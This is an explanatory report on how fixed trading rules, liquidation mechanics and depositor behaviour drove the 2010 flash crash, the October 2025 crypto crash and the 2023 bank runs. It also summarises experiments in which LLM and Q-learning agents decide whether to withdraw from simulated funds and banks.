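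Several exchanges then turned to a last resort called auto-deleveraging. When an exchange cannot sell a losing position and its insurance fund will not cover the loss, it closes the opposite positions of traders who are winning. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports about $2.05 billion of such closures that day on one exchange, Hyperliquid, with many accounts affected in a single five-minute window. An early wave of $177 million was mostly in minor coins, and a later one of $387 million was mainly in the largest coins, including bitcoin and ether. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange, but it may spread the selling, because a trader who had bet against a coin to offset a holding of it would suddenly lose that protection and have a reason to sell.

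After the first few minutes, none of this depended on anyone's judgement of the news. Hyperliquid's published rules for liquidation and auto-deleveraging leave no room for discretion (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026). *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain of liquidations as "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation set off fewer than one more on average. In the fire-sale formula, f was below 1, so the selling would eventually have died out on its own.

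The October 2025 crash also came without a common warning sign, in which price disturbances start to fade more slowly as a system becomes unstable. That sign preceded five of the seven crypto crashes since 2022 that the paper compares. Tariff news set off both the October crash and the April 2025 crash, which did show the sign, so the tariff trigger alone does not explain the difference. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) also points out that Binance, one of the largest exchanges, no longer publishes individual liquidations, so outsiders have to estimate them from other figures.

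### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" of 2010 began with a single order, and researchers know more about it than about the other episodes. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a joint account of it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds a study of every trade in the E-mini market, where the crash started. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and each contract was then worth roughly $50,000.

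At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used an algorithm with a sales target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute was 1,800. If volume doubled, so did the target. Volume usually rises in a panic, so the rule could speed up the selling when buyers were scarcest.

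At first there were enough buyers. High-speed traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the equivalent shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. But the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded about 6,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were offering about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted.

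Shortly before 2:45:28, high-speed traders quickly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier. They were also trading heavily with one another. In this "hot potato" phase, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The index fell another 1.7% in about the same time.

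By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number waiting that morning. The mutual fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 by then. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied almost at once and then began to recover.

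The disruption lasted longer in shares and exchange-traded funds. Many small investors had placed standing orders to sell if a price dropped to a certain level, and the fall triggered those orders after most buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

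### What high-speed traders did

The mutual fund's order came first, so the dispute is mostly about how much the high-speed traders added to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active intermediary accounts. Over the three days before the crash, these accounts made up about 34% of trading volume, and half of their trades came from orders they had left waiting for others to accept. They therefore supplied roughly a third of all the waiting orders that other traders accepted. On normal days, a handful of algorithms supplied much of the market's liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price.

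High-speed traders kept trading during the crash, though their share of volume dropped to about 29%. The proportion of their trades that came from waiting orders rose slightly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these firms' buying and selling was the same as on the three earlier days. But that relationship had never steadied prices over short periods, because high-speed traders tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling. Slower market makers normally did the reverse, but their pattern changed during the crash.

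The same data therefore partly support both sides of the dispute. High-speed traders did not start the crash or suddenly change how they traded. Near the end, though, they sold 2,000 contracts, which was far fewer than the mutual fund's 35,000 but almost twice as many as the buy orders left at 2:45:28. A trading habit that makes little difference in a deep market can do real damage when few buy orders remain, so an agent that has behaved well for years may not be safe in a crash.

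Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer another explanation, that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, so the mutual fund was selling only to the buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the evidence, prices for the same stocks had drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the joint report's account, because the order was large only in relation to the buyers it could reach.

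### Speed and missing buyers

Kyle and Obizhaeva offer a rough way to compare crashes. Their method uses the amount traders sold to predict how far prices should have fallen in each of five cases. They could not include the 2007 or 2014 episodes because no reliable figures exist for the trades that started them.

| Episode | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 46% | 25% |
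| Crash of October 1987 | 17% | 32% |
| One seller's order three days later | 6% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 11% | 9% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 0.6% | 5.1% |

They suspect that speed explains much of the gap between predicted and actual price falls. In 1929 lenders and brokers spread forced sales over several weeks, and prices fell about half as far as predicted. In 2010 the sales took minutes, and prices fell about eight times as far as predicted. They estimate that orders as large as the one in 2010 should occur several times a year. Most do no harm, probably because traders sell more slowly. Five cases cannot prove that speed is the cause, and other explanations are possible. In 1929, for instance, buyers had kept money ready for a crash they expected. Even so, the pattern fits the theoretical argument that faster selling moves prices further.

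A shortage of willing traders can disrupt a market even without forced selling. On 15 October 2014, traders rushed to buy 10-year US Treasury bonds, whose yield falls when their price rises. The yield moved within a range of 37 basis points (0.37 percentage points) but closed only 6 below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. it fell by about 16 basis points and recovered. Five US agencies investigated and found no single clear cause, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the contributing factors they named: changes in investors' positions and their view of global risk, fewer orders waiting in the market, and a shift in the flow of orders.

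Five agencies could not explain a twelve-minute swing in one of the world's most closely watched markets, so they might also struggle to establish whether AI agents had caused a similar one.

### What would be different with language models

The systems in these episodes followed fixed rules and did not interpret news. Portfolio insurers followed a formula, the 2010 algorithm followed a volume target, and crypto exchanges enforced a collateral requirement. An LLM trading agent might have noticed in 2010 that share prices were collapsing without any news about the companies, and declined to sell.

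Such judgement doesn't help once a lender or exchange takes control of a position. An exchange closes a position when its collateral runs out, whether a person, a formula or an LLM opened it. An agent that had borrowed ten times its own money on the morning of 10 October 2025 could have judged the tariff news perfectly and still lost everything by the evening. A fixed loss limit has a similar effect if the agent isn't allowed to override it.

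August 2007 is probably the closest precedent for the concern about monoculture. Agents built on the same model could gradually choose similar investments while markets were calm, and nobody might notice until one of them had to sell. In 1987, active traders sold because they could work out what portfolio insurers would do next, and an LLM agent that knows other agents' loss limits could reason the same way.

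The fastest phase of the 2010 crash is a weaker guide to how LLM agents would behave. High-speed traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while an LLM usually takes seconds to read and reason about a single new situation. An LLM agent is more likely to do the job of the mutual fund's staff, who chose the size of the order and handed it to an execution algorithm without setting a price limit. An agent could easily add a limit, but if many funds used the same agent and it also left the limit out, there would be many such orders instead of one.

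Someone who knows a fixed trading rule and how much money follows it can calculate in advance how much selling a 10% fall will cause. In 1987 market participants discussed the possibility that portfolio insurance, which followed such a rule, would cause a meltdown, and dismissed it. The calculation would be much harder for LLM agents, because their response could depend on a headline's wording and on which version of the model is running.

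Interpretation matters most when news is false. In 2013, a flash crash followed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account, according to INSEAD Knowledge. An LLM agent could look for a second source before selling, though copies of the same model might all fail to do so.

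## What past deposit runs show about corporate cash

Treasury agents would manage company balances too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, the same kind of money that left several US banks in March 2023. That episode shows how fast corporate cash already moves and how few depositors it takes to make a bank fail, but it cannot show how agents would behave, because people decided on those withdrawals.

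### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Nearly half of US venture-backed technology and life-science companies banked with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The bank had put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers $250,000 per depositor, so a company with $10 million at SVB could lose part of the other $9.75 million if the bank failed.

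On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. It also said two rating agencies were considering negative action. The same day, Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency companies, said it would close.

The run began the next morning. *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) describes a burst of talk about the bank among investors on Twitter. Tweets with its stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time, and Cookson and Schiller found that general discussion of the bank started about two and a half hours later. According to the magazine Financial History (2023), several venture capital firms emailed and texted the companies they had invested in, advising them to withdraw their money.

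By the end of Thursday, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion. That was almost 25% of SVB's $166 billion in deposits and nearly three times its capital, according to figures in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the bank closed the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Overnight, it told supervisors that it expected to lose more than $100 billion in deposits on Friday. Thursday's requests and Friday's expected withdrawals together came to about 86% of its deposits.

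SVB tried to transfer collateral so it could borrow, but it could not cover the payments it owed through the Federal Reserve, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. The news broke at 11:39 a.m. Eastern, less than 27 hours after the first burst of tweets.

### Who withdrew

The Federal Reserve's review focuses on supervision before the run. Staff wrote it in about seven weeks, and its *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023) warns that longer work could reach different conclusions. *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026) is a better source on the depositors. It uses transaction records from SVB, Signature and First Republic, which all failed in spring 2023, and finds that fully insured retail depositors generally stayed.

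The largest 0.5% of SVB's depositors held 39% of its deposits (American Banker, *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*), and 74% of those depositors ran (Banking Dive). Many of the largest depositors withdrew all or nearly all their money, possibly including what they kept in accounts for daily operations (RegReport, *Uninsured depositors*, 2026). Ten accounts held $13.3 billion, the FDIC's chairman told the Senate (Common Dreams, 2023). At a bank like SVB, a few dozen AI agents with the same model or instructions could do serious damage, far fewer than the thousands that warnings about AI often involve.

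All three routes to a run could have contributed. SVB's announcement was a common signal. The investors' emails were another, and they resemble a shared AI vendor because one adviser's opinion reached many companies at once. A company that knew others had received the same email also had reason to expect them to leave. Insured depositors stayed, but that does not show which route mattered, because they had little to lose whether the danger came from the bank's bonds or from other customers. The Federal Reserve says that investors and technology firms withdrew "in a coordinated manner", but it does not measure how many followed an adviser. The FDIC has not published the underlying records. Graham argues that it should in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*. With those records, outside researchers could check whether companies with the same investors left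 together.

Many of these depositors were probably right to leave. SVB had removed its protection against rising interest rates and changed its own risk assumptions instead of fixing the problem, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The FDIC later guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, absorbing an estimated $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). A careful treasury agent would also have had good reason to withdraw on 9 March, so SVB is weak evidence that agents would destroy a sound bank.

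### Twenty-two runs in three trading days

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) provides evidence on sounder banks. It uses confidential records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, to compare 663 banks' daily net outflows in March 2023 with each bank's own record over the previous year. All 663 sent at least 30 such payments a day. The paper counts a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March was more than five standard deviations above its average. On ordinary days, fewer than 0.2% of observations were that extreme.

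They found that 22 banks had runs, although only SVB and Signature failed in that period. Five banks had runs on Friday 10 March and 19 had runs on Monday 13 March, with some counted on both days. The outflows stopped on Tuesday as abruptly as they had begun, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog.

Large depositors caused nearly all of the outflows. Banks that suffered runs sent about three times more money than usual but only about 20% more payments. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals removed $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. The network that carries payroll, bills and most household transfers showed no comparable change. The Fedwire records do not identify the customers, so they cannot show whether a treasurer acted on a policy, a phone call or a tweet.

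Banks that had runs held less capital and cash on average, and more of their deposits were uninsured. But these weaknesses predicted runs only moderately well. Cipriani and colleagues ranked banks on cash, capital, uninsured deposits and unrealised bond losses. Thirty-seven banks were in the worst tenth on at least two measures and had no run, while nine of the 22 banks that had runs were not in the worst tenth on any. Much of the difference that these measures don't explain looks like the arbitrary shift in expectations that Diamond and Dybvig described.

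Being publicly traded mattered more. About 7.6% of listed banks had a run, compared with 1.0% of unlisted ones, and the gap hardly changed after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. A share price gives all depositors the same number to watch, and theory predicts that this makes even sound banks vulnerable. But share prices were a poor guide to which banks were in trouble. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell more than 20%, only nine had a run. Treasury agents with a rule to leave after a 20% fall would also have withdrawn from the other 21, and might have caused runs there.

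News about one bank also led depositors to withdraw money from others. On Friday, banks with runs sent about 90% of the day's payments by value after noon, by which time the FDIC had announced SVB's closure. The usual share is about two-thirds. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed deposits at SVB and Signature, which had both already closed. The guarantee did not formally cover other banks, so the runs at 19 banks on Monday do not clearly show whether guarantees work. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that some depositors may leave even when they expect full protection, because they do not want to use a failing bank.

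The surviving banks covered the withdrawals by borrowing, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. The surviving banks had the time and collateral to borrow, so their securities holdings barely changed and the run did not lead to a fire sale in bond markets. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that the banks eventually replaced the lost money with insured deposits, on which they paid higher interest.

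### Online attention and banking apps

Treasury agents may also read social media. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) measured each bank's exposure by how much Twitter users had discussed it before the crisis, so the run itself could not have caused the differences in exposure. During the run, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. Exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows that quarter at banks with other weaknesses.

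The amount of attention mattered, especially when many users retweeted a post, but a negative tone did not make the runs worse. An agent that counts mentions of a bank could therefore react to many people saying the bank is safe. However, the hourly results concern share prices, and most banks with steep price falls had no run.

Digital banking has also made customers more likely to move their deposits over a period of months when interest rates rise and they can earn more elsewhere. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, estimate that a Federal Reserve rate rise of 4.25 percentage points, roughly the increase in 2022, cuts deposit growth by 7.2% at banks without digital services and by 10.6% to 16.6% at digital ones, depending on how "digital" is defined. An early version of the paper, which they summarised for ProMarket, counted a bank as digital only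 if it had a mobile app with at least 300 reviews and an unusually large number of reviews for its size.

Koont and colleagues found that counties with more digital banks lost more deposits. They compared whole counties and used the places where banks already operated in 2009, before mobile banking spread, to separate the technology's effect from the possibility that digital banks simply attract customers who are more likely to move their money. The result suggests that the technology changed how customers behaved.

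Treasury agents that sweep idle cash into better-paying funds could take this further. When interest rates rise, a bank's bonds lose value, but the bank partly offsets the loss by continuing to pay little on deposits. If agents move deposits as soon as a better rate appears, the bank loses that income just as its bonds have lost value, and it would enter any later run weaker. Banks can respond by paying more, though this reduces their profits. Koont and colleagues cite a study of 17 mostly online banks that raised their rates more than traditional banks did and had no outflows.

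### Company rules that already move cash together

Many finance departments already follow written cash policies, with bank limits and rating rules like those that companies set for AI treasury agents. When companies have similar policies, they can respond to the same signal in the same way, even without AI.

In an invented example, 300 companies each keep $15 million at an A-rated bank. Their policies allow up to $20 million at an A-rated bank but only $5 million at a BBB-rated one. If an agency downgrades the bank to BBB, each company has to withdraw $10 million, and the bank loses $3 billion in deposits. If the outflow then causes another downgrade, the policies may require the companies to withdraw the remaining $1.5 billion.

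Rating triggers might have given little warning at SVB. Its ratings had been stable since 2015, and the first public sign of a possible downgrade came in the bank's own announcement on 8 March. A policy that relies on ratings leaves deposits in place for years and then moves them all at once.

Limits on how much a company keeps at each bank have a more mixed effect. They spread cash across banks in calm periods, so each company has less to lose from any single failure. The streaming company Roku disclosed that it had about $487 million at SVB, roughly 26% of its cash. A strict limit would have reduced both Roku's exposure and SVB's dependence on Roku's deposits. But a limit that shrinks when a bank's rating or share price falls gives companies a reason to withdraw.

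Companies also share advisers and software. On a money fund portal, a treasurer can compare and trade many funds. If hundreds of treasurers use the same portal, they see the same rankings and warnings. Until 2023, they could also watch for funds nearing a published liquidity level, below which US rules let a fund impose a redemption gate. PCBB (2026), a bank that serves smaller banks, says that treasury portals and wire-transfer tools sped up the 2023 outflows.

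Human treasurers apply these rules at different times, because some are on holiday, some ask the bank for an explanation, and some get permission to wait until the end of the month. A treasury agent could apply the same policy within a minute of the downgrade. If companies give agents their existing rules, withdrawals could happen closer together even if the agents' judgement is no more alike than that of the people they replace.

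### From ten hours to three minutes

SVB's depositors withdrew their money much faster than depositors in earlier large runs. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10.1% over 16 days in 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. Washington Mutual had far more insured deposits than SVB, which probably slowed its run, but only 15% of Continental Illinois's deposits were insured. Banks could already send large electronic wires in 1984, as Cipriani and colleagues point out. Depositors in 2023 were probably faster mainly because the same news and advice reached them within hours. AI treasury agents would shorten the time between receiving the news and ordering the transfer.

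Suppose a bank has $5 billion of cash and $20 billion of deposits, including $16 billion of uninsured corporate deposits. At the pace of the first day of SVB's 2023 run, it would lose a quarter of its deposits over a ten-hour day, or $500 million an hour, so its cash would last ten hours. Now suppose that treasury agents control some of the uninsured money and all order withdrawals, spread evenly over five minutes, while everyone else withdraws at the SVB pace.

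| Share of uninsured deposits that agents control | Amount agents withdraw | Cash runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 hours |
| 10% | $1.6 billion | About 7½ hours |
| 50% | $8 billion requested | About 3 minutes |

Agents could exhaust the cash on their own only if they controlled more than about 31% of the uninsured deposits ($5 billion of $16 billion). If they controlled less, they would shorten the run, but the bank would still have hours to borrow. The cash might run out before managers could respond if the agents' share was above that threshold. The example assumes that every agent decides to withdraw and that every payment goes through immediately.

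### What would slow the payments

The extra traffic would barely affect Fedwire itself. In late 2022 it averaged more than 750,000 transfers a day, worth over $4 trillion, so SVB's $42 billion was about 1% of normal value. A single transfer can be almost $10 billion. But each payment settles immediately from the sending bank's account at the Federal Reserve. Once the bank has used its balance and any overdraft the Fed allows, further payments have to wait.

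Approvals and fraud checks would cause more delay. Many companies require one employee to enter a wire and another to approve it, and the bank may screen it for fraud or phone the customer. If Signature's staff had spent three minutes on each of its 1,600 withdrawals, 40 employees would have needed two hours, however quickly an agent sent the orders. But a bank that slows withdrawals too noticeably may frighten more depositors, and a company that gives its agent full authority may already have agreed to skip the phone call.

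A treasury agent can also transfer cash in seconds if the company already has an account at another bank, but opening one usually requires identity checks that take days. On the Friday of the 2023 runs, payments to the very largest banks from the banks suffering runs increased more than sixfold. Cipriani and colleagues think this may be because large depositors already had accounts at the largest banks. An agent that keeps an account open at a second bank for emergencies would avoid the delay of opening one during a run.

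Fedwire's weekend closure provides the longest pause. Fedwire operates 22 hours a day on business days and closes from 7 p.m. on Friday until 9 p.m. on Sunday, Eastern time. The government announced its guarantee at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday 12 March 2023, less than three hours before Fedwire reopened. Two newer US payment networks, FedNow and RTP, never close. They limit each payment to $10 million, and banks often set lower limits, but at the $10 million limit two payments would have covered Signature's average withdrawal of $11.6 million.

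USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, fell below 88 cents on Saturday 11 March, when banks were closed but trading continued. Its issuer, Circle, had disclosed late on Friday that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was still at SVB. Circle needed open banks to redeem large amounts for dollars, and the exchange Coinbase suspended conversions into dollars until Monday, but holders could still sell USDC for other cryptocurrencies at any hour.

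Even if Circle had lost every dollar it had at SVB, each token would still have had almost 92 cents of reserves behind it. The price fell below that, presumably because holders worried about Circle's other banks or would accept a loss to get out before Monday. After the government guarantee, the price returned to about a dollar, so a trader who had bought at 88 cents made nearly 14% in two days. Trading agents might have bought at that discount and steadied the price. Round-the-clock redemption would have let Circle's customers get dollars sooner, but it could also have drained the reserves Circle could still reach before the government had announced anything.

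### A 30-day rule for a one-day run

The *liquidity coverage ratio* is an international rule on how much cash and easily sold assets a large bank must hold. The bank divides those assets by the net cash outflow it would expect in 30 days of stress, and the result must be at least 100%. SVB did not have to meet the US version of the rule.

The US rule sets expected 30-day withdrawals by a non-financial company at 40% of its ordinary uninsured deposits, but only 25% of those it needs for operations such as payroll. If all $16 billion of uninsured deposits in the example are operating accounts and the other $4 billion are stable retail deposits, with an assumed withdrawal rate of 3%, expected outflows are $4.12 billion. The bank's $5 billion in cash gives it a ratio of 121%, so it passes, although the cash would last ten hours at the 2023 pace and three minutes if agents control half the uninsured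 money. If the $16 billion are ordinary deposits, expected outflows rise to $6.52 billion and the ratio drops to 77%.

Assumptions like these would have been more than cautious enough for most banks in March 2023. Among banks that had a run and reported weekly figures, the typical one lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets in a week. But SVB's customers asked to withdraw 86% of its deposits in two days. The FDIC found that the largest depositors may have emptied their operating accounts, which makes the lower rate assumed for those accounts look especially doubtful. Companies keep payroll money at a bank partly because moving it takes work, and a treasury agent would do most of that work.

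## Experiments in which AI agents decide whether to withdraw

Three research teams have tested AI agents directly by having software act as investors or depositors and decide whether to withdraw. Their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, LLM agents never withdrew from a strong fund, while in another they caused about three in four viable banks to fail.

### Thirty AI investors in one fund

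The most detailed experiment is by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank. Fifty investors each own one share of a mutual fund. Twenty of them never redeem, and AI agents decide for the other 30. An agent that redeems gets $1, and the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise it. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

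2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody else redeems, $1.00 if 20 others do, and $0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. The fund's two thresholds are at θ = 0.5, below which redeeming is always the better choice, and about 0.77, above which staying is.

Anand and colleagues tested four conditions, varying what the agents knew about θ and whether the fund could default. The agents either knew θ exactly or each received a private signal that could be wrong by up to 0.01 in some runs and 0.05 in others. The fund either paid the amount in the formula for certain or carried default risk, in which case the 2θ in the formula became 2 with probability θ and zero otherwise. The average payoff is the same, so an investor who cares only about average returns should ignore the difference.

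Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning agents by having them play the game 500,000 times, and repeated this training 25 times. The LLM agents were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model whose written reasoning researchers can read in full. Each copy received a prompt with the rules and the goal of maximising its return, then decided once.

| Condition | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
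| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below about 0.56 and stay above it | All redeem below 0.5 and stay above 0.77, but split in between |
| θ known, default risk | Most redeem until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Private signals, no default risk | Close to theory with precise signals, too many redemptions with noisier ones | Close to theory |
| Private signals, default risk | Redeem at almost every θ when signals are precise | Not reported |

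Without default risk, the Q-learners ran needlessly only in the narrow range between θ = 0.5 and their switching point. That switching point matches the value for an investor who assumes that each of the others decides by coin toss, which is θ = 0.558. This is probably because the other agents do choose at random early in training, while they are still exploring. The tested values of θ were about 0.025 apart, so the match is only that precise.

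### The hot stove effect

With default risk, the Q-learners kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85. At that level, staying pays an average of $1.70 if everyone stays and $1.11 if all the others leave. Anand and colleagues attribute the mistake to the *hot stove effect*, a term that Jerker Denrell and James March took from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

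Suppose θ = 0.8 and all the investors stay. The fund pays $2 in four rounds out of five on average and defaults in the other, paying nothing, so an agent's estimate of the value of staying remains near 1.60. Its estimate for redeeming is 1.00, because redeeming always pays $1. At the experiment's learning rate, α = 0.1, each default cuts the estimate for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.60 to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94, which is below the estimate for redeeming. The chance that any given five rounds are all defaults is about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak will probably occur over thousands of rounds.

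Redeeming then looks better to the agent, so it redeems, collects its dollar and doesn't learn what staying would have paid. It can discover its mistake only through the random trials in its training, which fall from every decision at the start to fewer than 1 in 100 at the end.

Other agents make the error harder to undo. A default affects everyone who stayed, which lowers many agents' estimates at once. If the other 29 agents are already redeeming, a lucky trial of staying pays $1.31 instead of $2. That raises the agent's estimate from 0.94 to only 0.98, so it goes back to redeeming.

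The agents withdraw together mainly because they learned the same thing from the same defaults, so their behavior is closer to a response to a common signal than to herding. Anand and colleagues call the result a "lose-lose" equilibrium, in contrast to pricing experiments where learning algorithms colluded to their own benefit.

Anand and colleagues also changed the rules to see what causes the effect. When a default paid $0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2 and the agents no longer redeemed where staying was always better. When the fund could also run out of cash and leave some redeemers unpaid, the switching point rose to about 0.95. Slower learning only delayed redemption. At θ = 0.8, agents first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming, except the slowest learners, who were still staying when the simulation ended.

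How far this applies to real trading agents depends on how developers train them. An algorithm that gave every past result equal weight and kept trying both actions would settle near the correct 1.60. Anand and colleagues reply that endless experimenting is unrealistic because training is costly. Their argument is convincing for an agent that learns by trading real money, but less so for one that learns in a simulator, where no money is lost when a fund fails.

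### Identical copies that disagree

The LLM agents did the arithmetic almost perfectly. Anand and colleagues used another LLM to find, in each agent's reasoning, the number of redemptions at which the agent calculated that staying and redeeming pay the same. At θ = 0.55 the correct number is 13.3 and the agents' average was 13.6, and they were exactly right at nearly every other level of θ. They also handled default risk by working out the average payoff, so this risk barely affected their choices.

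The agents disagreed about what the other investors would do. At θ = 0.55, some agents stayed, reasoning that everyone would see the benefit of staying. Others redeemed because they expected a rush to the safe option, assumed an even split, or wanted only to avoid the worst outcome. The optimistic group grew as θ rose.

Anand and colleagues gave all 30 agents the same prompt and set the model's randomness to zero. Small numerical differences remained between calls to the model, and they were enough to change an agent's reasoning because the prompt gave no grounds for choosing among several valid arguments.

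Monoculture therefore did not make these agents all make the same choice in the range where runs are self-fulfilling, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. A divided group can still harm a fund, though, because at θ = 0.55, 14 redemptions are enough to make staying the losing choice. Anand and colleagues describe the outcome as unpredictable, but they ran each case only three times, which gives at best a rough idea of how much the total varies between trials.

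Once the agents received private signals, they all reasoned the same way. Each assumed that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, as the theory of global games predicts. The formula gives a cutoff of about 0.57. In one round at θ = 0.55, with signals wrong by up to 0.05, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed. The formula predicts about 22 redemptions on average, so it fit that round only loosely.

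More consistent agents are easier to predict but not necessarily safer. At θ = 0.52, all 30 signals would be below the cutoff, so every agent following the rule would redeem, although the fund would have paid each of them $1.04 if they had all stayed. The cutoff rises as the fund's assets become harder to sell. It is about 0.51 if the fund has to sell $1.05 of assets to raise a dollar and about 0.61 if it has to sell $1.35. The LLM agents' needless redemptions rose with the cutoff, so a supervisor could partly anticipate them from what a fund owns. The Q-learners with default risk and precise signals redeemed so often that the type of asset hardly mattered.

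### Fifteen depositors over twelve rounds

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested newer models in a game where each agent's decision changes the bank's condition for the others. Fifteen depositors have $15 in total in a bank, which holds $1.125 in cash and $15.075 in long-term assets. Each dollar of long-term assets pays $1.131 if the bank keeps it to the end, but only $0.85 if the bank sells it early. A depositor gets $1.00 for each dollar withdrawn, or $1.114 for each dollar left until the end if the bank survives.

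The agents play up to 12 rounds without knowing how many there will be. They see their own balance and the bank's totals from the previous round, and in the basic version they cannot communicate. The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass $8.48, or 57% of deposits. Depositors who stay gain 11 cents on the dollar if the bank survives and lose about 16 cents if it fails just beyond that point. Staying is therefore the better choice if the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving.

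Fu and colleagues ran five games with each of seven models, using the same model for all the depositors in a game. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games (77%). It failed in every game with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, in four games with Qwen3.8-Flash, in three with MiniMax-M3 and in none with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

In a second game, a borrower's eight lenders could demand repayment or extend their loans as these came due. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 games, 26 times before its first assets had matured. DeepSeek's model, which had saved every bank, lost all five of its games, while Claude Sonnet 5, which had lost every bank, saved the borrower in three of its five. Five games per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but a reversal this large suggests that a model's good behaviour in one kind of run may not carry over to another.

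In a third game, investors decided whether to fund a project and got their money back if it never started. Only 8 of 35 projects failed to start. Hesitating in this game does no lasting damage, unlike withdrawing early from the bank.

The design probably made bank runs more likely. Agents reported a probability of withdrawing rather than choosing whether to withdraw, and the simulator used that probability to draw the action at random. An agent that reported 7% in every round would have a 58% chance of withdrawing by the end of round 12. If all 15 agents did so, the bank would on average lose slightly more than it could survive, even though every depositor was strongly inclined to stay. The prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk.

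These features cannot explain all the failures, because the average reported probability rose towards 53% as the games went on. Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models with a stronger bank, which had more cash and better-paying assets, and it still failed in 17 of 20 games.

### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then let agents commit to leaving their money in the bank, with the simulator enforcing the promise. They tried three arrangements:

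- **Paid commitments:** the bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying a set time, payable only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements:** the bank asks depositors to sign, and signers can leave after one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** depositors organise themselves, see other members' balances, and can vote to publish the total they have committed. Leaving takes several rounds, and nobody can rejoin.

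| Failure rate | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
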